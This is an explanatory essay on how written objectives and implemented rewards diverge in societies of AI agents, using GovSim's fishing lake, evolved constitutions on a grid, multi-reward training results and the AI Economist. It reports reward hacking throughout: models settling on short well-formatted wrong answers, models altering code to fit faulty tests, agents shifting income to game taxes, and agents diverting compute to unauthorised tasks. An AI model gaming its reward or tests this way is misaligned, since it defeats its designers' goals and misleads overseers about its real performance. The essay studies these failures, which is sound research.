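# How stated objectives and implemented rewards come apart in societies of AI agents

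## How a written objective becomes a reward

An AI agent is a program, now usually one that runs on a large language model, that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. An agent society is a group of these agents acting in one shared world, so that each agent's actions change what the others face. Researchers build such societies to study cooperation and markets on a small scale, and companies set teams of agents to work on the same code or the same accounts. The designers start by writing down what the society is for. This written objective does not by itself train an agent or decide which agents stay, so they also need a scorer, which is a program, judge or rule that turns behaviour into a number or a pass/fail verdict. They then attach rewards to the scorer's output, and those rewards may promote something quite different from the written objective.

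### The chain in a fishing village

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulated world small enough to check by hand. Five language-model agents play fishers who share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The program carries out all the catches at once and publishes them, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. A run lasts 12 months. Starting from a full lake, the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, 10 each, because the 50 tons left behind double back to 100.

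Suppose the designer's instruction is "prosper without emptying the lake". Several things stand between that sentence and what the fishers do.

| Link | What it is | In the village |
|---|---|---|
| Stated objective | What the designers say, in words, that the society should achieve | "Prosper without emptying the lake" |
| Society score | The one number a scorer gives to the whole society's behaviour | The village's total catch over 12 months |
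| Individual reward | The number or consequence that shapes one agent's behaviour, through training, selection or survival | That agent's own catch |
| World | The rules under which agents earn their rewards | Simultaneous catches, monthly doubling, collapse below 5 tons |
| Believed scorer | What the agents think the scorer checks, rightly or wrongly | Perhaps the catch alone, perhaps the lake as well |

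Using total catch as the reward is an assumption made for this example. Piatti and colleagues report survival time, total gain, efficiency, equality and over-use separately because, they argue, no single number can track the whole state of such a game. But a designer who wants to optimise the village usually needs one number, and total catch is the obvious candidate.

The society score can reward emptying the lake. A village that fishes 50 tons every month for a year lands 600 tons and leaves the lake full. A village that does the same for 11 months and then takes all 100 tons in the twelfth lands 650 tons and leaves nothing, yet it scores higher. GovSim's own efficiency measure, taken alone, gives both villages 100%, because it compares the total catch with 600 tons and doesn't count anything above that.

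The individual reward adds a different problem. Let one agent take 20 tons in a month when the others take 10. The lake restarts at 80 tons, and to refill it the village must land 30 tons the next month where it would have landed 50. If the five share that cut equally, each gives up 4 tons. The greedy agent is 6 tons ahead and the village as a whole is 10 behind. (A difference reward, which pays an agent the society score minus what that score would have been without its action, would charge the agent for the full 10.)

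*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed reward signals from worlds with too few constraints, though it concedes that the boundary is fuzzy. If a bug let a fisher submit two catches in one month, the simulator would need fixing, because changing the price of fish would not solve the problem. Agents' behavior also depends on how they expect to be scored. An agent that expects an inspection of the lake at the end of the year will fish differently from one that expects a tally of catches, regardless of how they are actually scored.

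The implemented scores and rewards together favour some outcomes over others, and this ranking is the realised objective. In this village, it is closer to "land fish before the others do" than to the objective the designer wrote.

In the 2024 runs, several models, including Llama-3-70B and Claude-3 Haiku, collapsed the fishery after one month, with each agent having caught 20 tons, a fifth of the lake. With restraint, each would have caught 120 tons over the year. GPT-4o, the best of the fifteen models, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs, averaged over the fishery and two other worlds with the same arithmetic. These figures are now out of date. *Theory of Scene* (2026) shows a fishery run in which agents first work out whether their roles overlap and whether they share the resource, and all five then take 10 tons from the full lake. The early collapses are also weak evidence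 about rewards, because Piatti and colleagues trace most of them to poor reasoning about long-term effects and used existing models that had not been trained with the catch as a reward. GovSim therefore shows the structure of the dilemma, but not what happens when a system actually optimises the reward.

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the stated objective. The formal version comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a true reward with a proxy, the stand-in that a designer actually optimises, and they call the proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. A proxy is hackable, then, if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) π and π′ such that

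J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the expected total reward. The two villages above are such a pair.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 when clean. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth twice as much. Roughly, a designer can leave out details if together they matter less than any single detail included.

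The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues is that if the agent may randomise freely between actions, any proxy that is neither constant nor hackable must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. Safe simplifications exist only when the set of policies is restricted, for instance to a finite list. Skalse and colleagues note that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. They cite earlier experiments with hand-made proxies in which optimisation led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

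Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), find this standard too restrictive because almost every useful proxy fails it. They define hacking relative to a reference policy, an ordinary way of behaving under which the proxy and true reward correlate. Optimising the proxy counts as hacking when it leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this condition as J_true(π\*) < J_true(π_ref), where π\* maximises the proxy. With 10 tons each as the reference, the village that empties its lake in December has hacked its score only if the designer values a living lake at more than the 50 extra tons. The strict definition suits testing whether a reward is safe under any amount of optimisation, but the looser one seems more useful for judging an actual run because it supplies a baseline.

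Once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after a 1975 paper on British monetary management by the economist Charles Goodhart. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how it happens in language models. Early in training, a high proxy reward goes with real quality. Stronger optimisation then pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score depends on surface features. The paper also cites evidence that a model that practises exploiting these features can learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, which is one way a believed scorer forms.

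*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) gives a simple model of how an agent divides its effort among the qualities of its work. Let w be the designer's weight on a quality, r the weight that the evaluation gives it, and λ, between 0 and 1, the degree to which evaluation drives the agent. The agent gives a quality the weight λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, but only (1 − λ)w if the evaluation omits it. Because its effort is limited, the agent puts less into the omitted qualities than the designer would, even if it partly shares the designer's aims. The result depends on the substantive assumption that the agent's behaviour fits this formula.

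*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) distinguishes misspecification, where the reward fails to express what the developer wants, from cases where the reward is right but the trained model still learns something else. Only misspecification involves a difference between the stated objective and the implemented reward.

### Four ways to optimise a society

A reward affects behaviour only when some process pushes behaviour towards it. The most familiar process is training, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that actions with high reward become more likely. The reward may come from a model of human preferences, an AI judge, or a mechanical check such as a set of software tests. In a society of agents, several may train at once, so each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn.

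A designer can also search over the agents' instructions without changing the weights. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a small grid, in two teams with building projects to complete. They gave the agents a constitution, a ranked list of behavioural rules in plain language. A language model proposed changes to the rules, the researchers simulated each candidate twice, and each new round built on high-scoring versions, for up to 30 rounds. The society score rose from 0.249 under a constitution of the "helpful, harmless, honest" sort to 0.556 under the evolved one. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares this outside search with a version in which the agents amend their own constitution by majority vote every ten turns. In that version, agents with their own survival at stake choose the rules, instead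 of the people who wrote the society score.

The third process is elimination, which doesn't require any individual agent to learn. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of twenty agents that differed only in their prompts and did arithmetic with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for an error, while the other charged them 1 unit per token, the unit of text that language models generate. Bankrupt agents were removed and replaced by agents with reworded copies of profitable agents' prompts. The experimenters didn't tell the agents the payment rule or give them any feedback.

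Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market but fell from 37% to 10% in the second, where average length dropped from 309 tokens to 160. Neither market rewarded wrong answers, but an average agent in the second began by losing about 209 units a round, enough to go bankrupt in the fifth, and the prompts that survived told the model to skip its working ("Silence is mandatory"). A control with random replacement ended at 67% accuracy, so the rewording of prompts does not explain the collapse. The design is simple, with one model, one task and no interaction between agents, but it isolates the effect of selection.

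Elimination can also work against another process in the same society. In Kumar and colleagues' world, an "Overseer" removes the agent with the lowest contribution every ten turns. Survival therefore depends on rank, so an agent can protect itself by lowering a rival's contribution just as it can by raising its own. The search over constitutions rewards peace, because the society score subtracts points for conflict, but the survival rule gives agents an incentive for conflict. Vallinder and Hughes, in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), combine elimination with imitation. Their agents play a donation game, the richer half survives, and newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

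Finally, agents adapt within a run, even though their weights stay fixed. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which a model's output changes the world and the changed world shapes its next output. In this loop, the model optimises an objective, which may never have been stated, and causes harmful side effects. Because this happens during use, a check that ends at deployment will miss it. *COBALT* (2026) still finds a considerable amount of in-context reward hacking in recent models, which change their code to fit faulty test results.

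### What many agents change

With a single agent, a designer can ask which behaviour earns the most reward and inspect that. A society settles, if it settles at all, into an equilibrium, a set of behaviours from which no single agent gains by changing its own. (Wang and Huang use the word for one agent's best choice, which is a different thing.)

A fisher alone on the lake, rewarded for its own catch and with no known final month, stops at 50 tons because taking ten more now would reduce its catch next month by twenty. In this case, the reward leads to the intended behavior. If five fishers each have the same reward, one who takes ten extra tons loses only four next month, because all five share the loss.

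Manheim (2018) gives a harsher model of this in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, with overfishing as an example. Each agent's measure is its own variable x. Each agent's goal is a constant a plus the sum of everyone's x until the sum passes a threshold T, and a minus the sum after that. With T at 50, five agents at 10 each reach a + 50. If one moves to 11, its measure rises, but every agent's goal drops to a − 51. The agents are collaborating but cannot observe each other's variables. GovSim's lake is gentler, since a catch of 51 tons still leaves 98 for the next month.

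The threshold model belongs to the first of five failure modes on Manheim's list:

1. Accidental steering: several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate, where measures stop tracking goals. Two pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other, took a biology book to tens of millions of dollars.
2. Coordination failure: agents with compatible goals clash, like research groups that spend on competing for grants what they could have spent on research.
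3. Adversarial optimisation: one agent exploits the gaps in another's model of the world, as when traders bait others into buying.
4. Input spoofing and filtering: an agent plants false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hides true evidence.
5. Goal co-option: an agent controls the system that another runs on, and alters its reward, data or output.

The paper is conceptual, with toy models and no experiments. Manheim counts a case as a multi-agent failure when an agent that could do well harms its own outcome because of what other agents do, with or without malice. This definition leaves out cases that matter here, in which all the agents do well and only the designer loses. For example, if the five fishers split the lake evenly in the twelfth month, each lands more fish than it would under restraint, but the fish population collapses.

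An agent's reward also depends on how the others respond. Suppose the other four respond to an agent that overfishes by excluding it the next month. The agent gains 10 tons and then loses 10, so fishing 10 tons each can be an equilibrium. The threat works only while the agents expect more months. Vallinder and Hughes didn't tell their agents the number of rounds, to keep them from changing their play near the end. If the other four instead ask for the whole lake, restraint by the fifth saves no fish, so emptying the lake in the first month is also an equilibrium under the same reward. Manheim notes that such bad equilibria can be stable and hard to leave, even among agents that share goals.

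Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, derives a similar split for an economy of firms. Each firm's AI agent divides computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns it a proxy score. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely a shared loss becomes. This loss cuts profits but doesn't affect the proxy score. Useful work is worth less to an agent when the others divert more, so the same reward can support both a low-diversion and a high-diversion equilibrium. If the probability of the loss is fixed, there is only one equilibrium. The analysis is theoretical and uses no empirical data. To get a sense of scale, Pinter asked language models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates gave a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion.

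## Scores that miss the society's stated welfare

A society score should rank societies in the order that the designers' stated goals imply. Total catch, the fishing village's score, fails this test. The evolved constitutions of Kumar and colleagues allow a closer check in a richer world, because they published the condition for success in words, the formula that their search maximised, a reason for each term and the scoring code.

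### A score for six agents on a grid

The six agents share a 6 × 6 grid for 40 turns. Three form the Shelter team, which needs 150 units of wood, and three form the Market team, which needs 120 of stone and 30 of gems. Each agent sees only its own square and those around it, and takes one action per turn. It can move, gather, deposit, give, send a message or rest. It can also attack another agent, with a 25% chance of killing it, or try to steal, with a 40% chance of success. The Overseer removes the lowest depositor on turns 10, 20, 30 and 40, so at most two agents can remain at the end.

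In words, the society succeeds if it completes both projects and each team still has a living member at turn 40. If all the survivors belong to one team, it fails, however much it has gathered. The formula, which Kumar and colleagues call the Stability Score, is

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C).

Productivity P is the average progress of the two projects, from 0 to 1. Survival V is the share of the six agents alive at the end. Conflict C is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1. The justification, drawn from welfare theory, is that P reflects the utilitarian interest in total output, V reflects the philosopher John Rawls's concern for a society's worst-off members, and C reflects the harm that agents do to others.

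GPT-OSS-120B, a language model, both played the agents and rewrote the rules. The search kept three populations of ten constitutions and copied the best fifth of each into a neighbouring population every five rounds. Kumar and colleagues then compared the winning constitution with three others, running each ten times. The first, "Zero-Sum", tells agents to sabotage, hoard and put themselves first. The second tells them to be helpful, harmless and honest. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote the third in a single attempt.

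| Constitution | Productivity term | Survival term | Conflict term | Published S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-Sum | 0.131 | 0.000 | −0.200 | 0.000 |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 0.149 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.249 |
| Model-written | 0.254 | 0.100 | −0.018 | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 0.456 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.556 |

(The terms for the model-written constitution add up to 0.336, slightly more than its published score.)

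The evolved constitution's top rule, "Deposit First", requires an agent carrying something its team needs to deposit it before doing anything else. Agents under the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules spent 62% of their actions on messages and gifts, and sometimes broadcast the location of wood while still holding some. Under the evolved rules, that share fell to 0.9%. Agents also built more and committed no violence, which is an improvement however the objective is interpreted.

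The model-written constitution's score of 0.332 is less informative. Kumar and colleagues say its designer had explicit knowledge of the objective, and they take the low score as evidence against writing rules in one go. But in the prompt in their appendix, they give Claude neither the formula nor the success condition, and they tell it that there is no explicit winner. The score therefore reflects Claude's guess at what the designers wanted as much as its skill in writing rules.

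### The formula against the words

The survival term cannot serve its purpose, because the Overseer removes four agents whatever the rules are, and no rules can protect the agents at the bottom. V therefore never exceeds 1/3, and the term adds at most 0.100, which is what three of the four constitutions receive. Rules can only lower V, by letting agents kill each other on top of the four removals, as they did under Zero-Sum. In this world, V is therefore a constant plus a second penalty for violence. The rewriting model also received no survival figure, since its prompt listed only S, productivity and conflict.

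The weights also imply trade-offs that nobody stated in words. One attack or theft lowers S by 0.02, as much as 12 units of wood raise it. One extra death lowers S by 0.05, equivalent to 30 units of wood. C reaches its maximum at the tenth act of violence, so further acts don't directly lower S.

Negative scores are also clipped to zero. Without the clip, Zero-Sum would score −0.069. Kumar and colleagues defend the clip as a standard assumption that welfare cannot be negative, but it gives very different bad societies the same score. If everyone is dead and C is at its ceiling, S is 0 whether the agents built nothing or 40% of both projects. A search that starts among such societies therefore has no basis for ranking them. The scoring function in the appendix has no clip, but the log of the search records the Zero-Sum starting point as 0.000, with 2% productivity, so another part of the program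 probably applies one.

The most serious gap is that S has no term for the success condition, and the scoring function in the appendix doesn't add one. The comparison below is a calculation from the published formula, not an experiment that Kumar and colleagues ran.

| | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Both complete | Both complete |
| Attacks and thefts | None | One |
| Survivors | Two, both from Shelter | One from each team |
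| S | 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60 | 0.50 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.58 |
| Success condition | Fails | Succeeds |

The formula ranks the failure above the success, and 0.60 is the highest score this world allows. A search could therefore reach the theoretical maximum with a society that its designers count as failed. (Setting the two rankings side by side like this works as an audit test for almost any scorer.)

The published runs raise the same problem. The ten runs of the evolved constitution scored between 0.550 and 0.570. With two survivors and no conflict, a society that finished both projects would have scored 0.600. Productivity must therefore have been between 0.90 and 0.94, so every run left at least one project unfinished and failed the success condition. A near miss is much better than 30% productivity, and S rightly scores it higher, but a score of 0.556 doesn't show that the success rate was zero.

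Even P is hard to interpret. According to the appendix, an agent gathers one unit per turn, and the two projects need 300 units between them. After the Overseer's removals, the society has only 180 turns of labour. Agents that did nothing but gather would collect at most 180 units, far short of the 91% that the evolved constitution reportedly reached. Either gathering yields more than one unit per turn or the code sets smaller targets.

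Kumar and colleagues tested whether their results depend on the weights. In 27 combinations, the evolved constitution stayed ahead of "helpful, harmless, honest", which stayed ahead of Zero-Sum. This gives less support than it appears to, because the first two constitutions differ only in P, so any positive weight on P ranks them in the same order. Varying the weights also cannot reveal whether the score is missing a term.

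In the follow-up study, *Internal vs. External*, the grid runs for 80 turns and one agent is removed every ten, so all six are gone by turn 60 and V is 0 in every run. The evolved rules still average 0.458. In the best run, the agents finished both projects and scored 0.500. Under the same formula, a society with two survivors and 70% of the work done would score 0.45, below the 0.458 average for runs with no survivors.

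### A benchmark that shrinks with the world

*Internal vs. External* also applies the formula to a public goods game, where it has a different fault. Each of six agents receives 10 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by a number m and divides it equally among the living agents. At m = 1.5, each agent ends the round with 15 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 10 if nobody contributes, but each would earn more by holding back while the others contribute. An agent may also spend a token to take three from another agent. Every ten rounds the Overseer removes the poorest agent, and the game ends after 40 rounds.

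The search at m = 1.5 found three rules: contribute all 10 tokens, spend one token to punish a player who gave less, and announce each round that you will contribute. *Internal vs. External* then tested the same rules at m = 0.75, where contributing destroys value because full contribution turns 10 tokens into 7.5. The evolved constitution, which had scored best at m = 1.5, now scored worst at 0.477, compared with 0.536 for rules the agents voted on during play and 0.513 for no constitution. The paper presents this as the danger of optimising for one set of incentives and deploying under another.

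The ranking at m = 0.75 is right, but the evolved constitution's own score barely moved: 0.470 at m = 1.5, 0.475 at m = 1 and 0.477 at m = 0.75. The appendix shows why. P is the agents' average wealth divided by a benchmark, the "Pareto wealth", which is what agents earn when everyone contributes everything. "Pareto-optimal" describes an outcome that nobody can improve on for one person without making another worse off. Full contribution fits this description at 1.5, but at 0.75 everyone would gain by keeping their tokens. The benchmark falls from 15 tokens a round to 7.5 all the same, in step with the agents' earnings, so the ratio stays near 0.75. (It is 0.75 and not 1 apparently because the average includes removed agents, whose wealth has stopped growing.)

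Multiplying P by the benchmark gives the wealth behind each score. The token figures here are calculated from the published averages, per agent and per round, with removed agents included.

| Rules | m = 1.5 | m = 1 | m = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved | 0.470 (11.1 tokens) | 0.475 (7.5) | 0.477 (5.7) |
| Voted | 0.380 (8.4 tokens) | 0.465 (7.3) | 0.536 (6.5) |
| None | 0.332 (7.0 tokens) | 0.422 (6.4) | 0.513 (6.2) |

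As m falls, every group becomes poorer and every score rises. Within a column, the same rules are best by score and by tokens, so the destroyed value shows up in the score only when it is compared with the scores of other rules run in the same world. Someone who monitored a deployed society by its Stability Score would have seen a slight improvement while its agents lost half their income. *Internal vs. External* attributes the rise in the other two rows to agents responding sensibly to the new incentives, but that rise too comes largely from the smaller benchmark.

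The conflict term in this game is doubtful too. The main text defines it as free-riding within a team, but the appendix defines it as the share of tokens that agents spend on punishment. It is zero in all 90 runs of the multiplier test. Yet at m = 1.5, without punishment, P cannot fall below 0.50, its value when nobody contributes, and nine of the ten runs without a constitution ended below that. Either agents punished each other and the term didn't include it, or the simulator removes tokens in a way that the appendix doesn't describe.

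### Why weighted sums drift towards the easiest term

The Stability Score is a weighted sum, as are many of the rewards that developers use to train language models. A sum doesn't show where its points came from. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the right format and a controlled length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of a possible 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Although none of the three rewards was faulty on its own, the model had settled on short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn 2 points.

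An explanation comes from Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They consider a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary one, such as brevity, each either earned or not. A model can follow one of two strategies:

- The auxiliary strategy always earns the auxiliary reward, and with probability η it earns the primary reward as well.
- The primary strategy earns both rewards with the same probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

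Suppose the combined reward f is symmetric, meaning that it pays the same for either reward alone. The auxiliary strategy's average lead is then

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0)),

where f(1,0) is the payment for one reward alone and f(0,0) the payment for none. The lead is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1, that is, whenever the hard task sometimes fails. With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and a plain sum, the primary strategy gives a correct answer 91% of the time and still trails by 0.09. Li and colleagues analyse GRPO, a training method that samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The auxiliary strategy receives more reinforcement, so the model uses it more often, and in the end uses nothing else, even if it began by favouring the primary one. The proof covers an averaged version of training with two yes-or-no rewards.

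Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on hard mathematics problems and measured how often at least one of four attempts was correct. This success rate was 0.634 when correctness was the only reward. When they added an equal reward for answers under 200 tokens, the rate fell to 0.220 and the average answer shrank to nine tokens, just a boxed guess with no reasoning. In another setting, the second reward was for giving a negative answer, though only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. Nearly every answer became negative, and the success rate fell to 0.041.

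Giving the easy reward a smaller weight does not reliably prevent the loss of accuracy. At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, Qwen3-4B kept its accuracy in the negative-answer setting but lost it in the brevity setting, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B lost it in both. This happens because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's spread. When every answer to a hard problem is wrong, some answers earn 0.1 and the rest 0, but the division gives the same result as if they had earned 1 and 0, so the smaller weight has no effect on the problems where the primary reward is hardest to earn.

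Li and colleagues instead reward brevity only when the answer is correct. A wrong answer earns 0, a correct long one 0.5 and a correct short one 1. Trained with this rule, Qwen3-4B reached 0.581, and its answers were 44% shorter than those of the model trained on correctness alone. The rule requires one reward that clearly comes first, and Li and colleagues leave open what to do when several have equal priority. A society that owes something to each of its members may well be such a case.

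Yuan and colleagues keep the weighted sum of rewards but adjust the weights during training, raising them for rewards that lag, fluctuate or stop improving. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with adjusted weights. They also report an "overall" figure, the plain average of accuracy, format and length. The model trained with fixed weights scores higher on this figure, 75.4 to 66.8, so choosing between the two models by it would select the one that training had made worse at mathematics.

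The search over constitutions shows a milder version of the drift. Between the first and fourth rounds, S rose from 0.104 to 0.147 while productivity stayed at 9%, so the gain came from less violence. Ending violence is easy because agents only have to stop, and a society in which all six agents rest for 40 turns scores 0.100. One search with a single population got stuck at 0.255, with agents spending 65% of their actions on communication. The best search went on to improve productivity, because violence cannot fall below zero and peaceful agents are free to build. The theorem doesn't apply to a search over rules, and here reducing violence is compatible with raising productivity.

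### Multiplying the terms

A designer can also multiply the terms, so that a society scoring zero on one scores zero overall. The best-known example, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), predates language-model societies. It describes a small economy in which learning agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. A second learner, the planner, sets an income tax rate for each bracket, and the agents share the revenue equally. Each agent's reward rises with its coins after tax and falls with its labour. The planner's score is equality times productivity. The learned taxes scored 16% higher than taxes set by a standard formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. The journal version (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) reports a margin of over 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten.

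Multiplying equality by productivity still sets how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. If equality runs from 0 to 1, an economy that makes 1,000 coins at an equality of 0.5 scores the same as one that makes 500 at an equality of 1. The product also leaves out labour, which lowers every agent's own reward. Zheng and colleagues also tried a utilitarian score, the average of the agents' utilities with more weight on low incomes. The ranking of two existing tax systems depended on which score they used. The Saez taxes always beat a version of the US federal schedule on the utilitarian score, but often lost to it on equality times productivity.

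The agents learned to game the tax schedule. In the four-agent economy, the learned tax rates were highest on income between 39 and 160 coins and lower on both sides. With hypothetical rates of 50% inside that range and 10% outside it, an agent that earns 150 coins in each of two years pays about 119 in tax, while one that earns 300 in one year and nothing in the next pays about 78. High-income agents learned to reduce their taxes this way, by moving work between tax years without hiding any income. This didn't happen under the federal schedule, where rates only rise with income, so uneven earnings don't reduce tax. The planner's taxes still performed better despite the gaming, because the planner trained against agents that were adapting to it. A schedule tuned on agents that don't adapt would not have that protection.

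Multiplying the rewards does not reliably prevent the drift either. If both rewards are yes-or-no, multiplying them rewards the model only when it earns both. Li and colleagues also tested this rule. With the brevity reward, Qwen3-4B fell to 0.219, no better than with the sum.

Later projects replace the trained networks with language models. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model that sets taxes achieved more equality than the Saez formula without a large loss of productivity. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 workers with personas and incomes drawn from US census data. The workers choose how many hours to work, a planner revises the tax brackets each simulated year, and in one version the workers vote on whether to keep the planner. The workers and the planner all run on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

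The planner in *LLM Economist* maximises the sum of each worker's utility divided by that worker's pre-tax income. The division is meant to favour the poor, but current income depends on how much a worker chooses to work, so a tax can raise the score while making a worker worse off. A worker with a utility of 10 and an income of 100 adds 0.10 to the score. If a new tax leads the same worker to work less, and income falls to 50 and utility to 8, the worker adds 0.16. The formula allows this, but whether a planner would find and use it is an empirical question. Weights fixed in advance, for example from each worker's skill, would remove the incentive.

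## Dividing a society's score among its members

Each agent acts on its own reward, so a society score can rank societies exactly as the designers intend and still fail to produce a good one. The designers must also decide how much of the society's score goes into each member's reward. If they divide it badly, agents that are very good at earning their rewards will lower the society score.

*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* summarises a theory of this division that Tumer and Wolpert worked on at NASA's Ames Research Center. The theory covers any group in which each agent tries to maximise its own reward while a designer rates the group as a whole. Its central ideas are alignment and learnability.

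### Alignment and learnability

Let z be the actions of all the agents together and G(z) the society score. An agent's reward is aligned, or "factored" in Tumer and Wolpert's terms, if every change in the agent's own action that raises its reward also raises G, whatever the other agents are doing. Their formal definition uses the share of the agent's possible actions that would have scored no better than the one it chose, with the other agents' actions fixed. The reward is aligned if this share is always the same under the agent's reward as under G. In an equilibrium, every agent's share is 1 under its own reward, so with aligned rewards no agent could raise the society score by changing only its own action.

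A reward is learnable if it responds more to the agent's own action than to other agents' actions. Tumer and Wolpert measure this as the change in expected reward when the agent switches from one action to another, divided by how much the reward varies for other reasons, mainly the other agents' actions.

Designers could instead try to model the whole society and solve for the best rewards. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, a longer account of the theory, rejects this approach for large systems because an accurate model of many learning programs is extremely hard to build, and working backward from it to the best rewards is even harder. Aligned and learnable rewards are easier to aim for, but the *Introduction* acknowledges that designers may have to assume, without a full proof, that such rewards lead to a high society score.

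The simplest aligned reward is G itself, paid to every agent. It is often a poor one to learn from, and it gets worse as the society grows, because each agent's effect on G disappears among everyone else's. The difference reward comes from repairing this. Start with G and subtract some quantity c that depends only on what the other agents do:

g_i = G(z) − c(others' actions).

When agent i changes its action and the others don't, c stays the same, so g_i changes by exactly as much as G. The reward is therefore aligned for any choice of c, and the designer is free to choose the c that removes the most noise. A good candidate is the score the society would have had without agent i's action:

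D_i = G(z) − G(z without i's action).

Most of what the other agents contribute appears in both the score with the agent and the score without it, so it cancels. Designers usually define "without" by replacing the agent's action with a fixed default, such as doing nothing. Tumer and Wolpert call this version the Wonderful Life Utility and show that it is aligned for any default. Their other version, the Aristocrat Utility, subtracts the average score over all the actions the agent might have taken. Under some simplifying approximations it is the most learnable reward of this kind, but the average can be hard to compute.

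### A pot shared by four agents

Suppose each agent can either work or rest. Working lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and adds 3 to a pot that all the agents share equally. The society score is the sum of everyone's payoffs, so each worker adds 3 − 1 = 2 to it. With four agents, the score is 8 if all of them work and 0 if none do.

If each agent's reward is its own payoff, an agent that works gets back a quarter of the 3 it adds and loses 1, a net change of 3/4 − 1 = −0.25. Resting is better for it whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to work, and everyone gets 0 instead of the 2 they would each get if all worked. This free-riding gets worse in larger groups, because an agent in a group of n gets back 3/n from its own work, which is less than the 1 it loses by working once there are more than three agents.

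Rewarding every agent with the society's total corrects the sign of the incentive, so working raises an agent's reward by 2. But each other agent also raises that reward by 2 when it works. If the others work or rest at random with equal probability, the standard deviation of their combined effect is the square root of n − 1, which is about 1.7 with four agents and about 10 with a hundred. Using the average instead of the total doesn't help, because it shrinks the agent's own effect and the noise from the others by the same factor.

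The difference reward is 2 for an agent that works and 0 for one that rests, regardless of the others.

| Reward | Effect of working, 4 agents | Noise from others, 4 agents | Effect of working, 100 agents | Noise from others, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | −0.25 | 0.65 | −0.97 | 0.15 |
| Society's total | +2 | 1.7 | +2 | 10 |
| Difference reward | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |

In a large society, agents learn far more easily from their own payoffs than from the society's total. A designer who compares rewards by how quickly training converges would therefore prefer individual payoffs, which lead every agent to rest.

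Tumer and Wolpert's test problem has the same structure. A designer has a set of measuring devices, each with its own fixed error, and wants the subset whose average error is closest to zero. One agent per device decides whether to include it, using a simple learning program that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each choice. With 100 agents and 200 time steps, averaged over 1,000 runs, agents that received the society score had difficulty learning and did worse than a search that keeps a new selection only if it improves the result. Agents that received the Aristocrat Utility did best. With 1,000 agents, their result was up to twenty times better than the search's.

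The Wonderful Life Utility did not scale in the same way. As Tumer and Wolpert added devices, its results improved at about the same rate as picking devices at random, although it is just as aligned as the Aristocrat Utility. The choice of what to subtract can therefore matter a great deal among aligned rewards. Wolpert and Tumer's earlier paper, *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, reports that the Aristocrat Utility and a new variant of the Wonderful Life Utility can do significantly better than their previous rewards, which had already outperformed giving every member the total score as its reward.

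### Lazy agents

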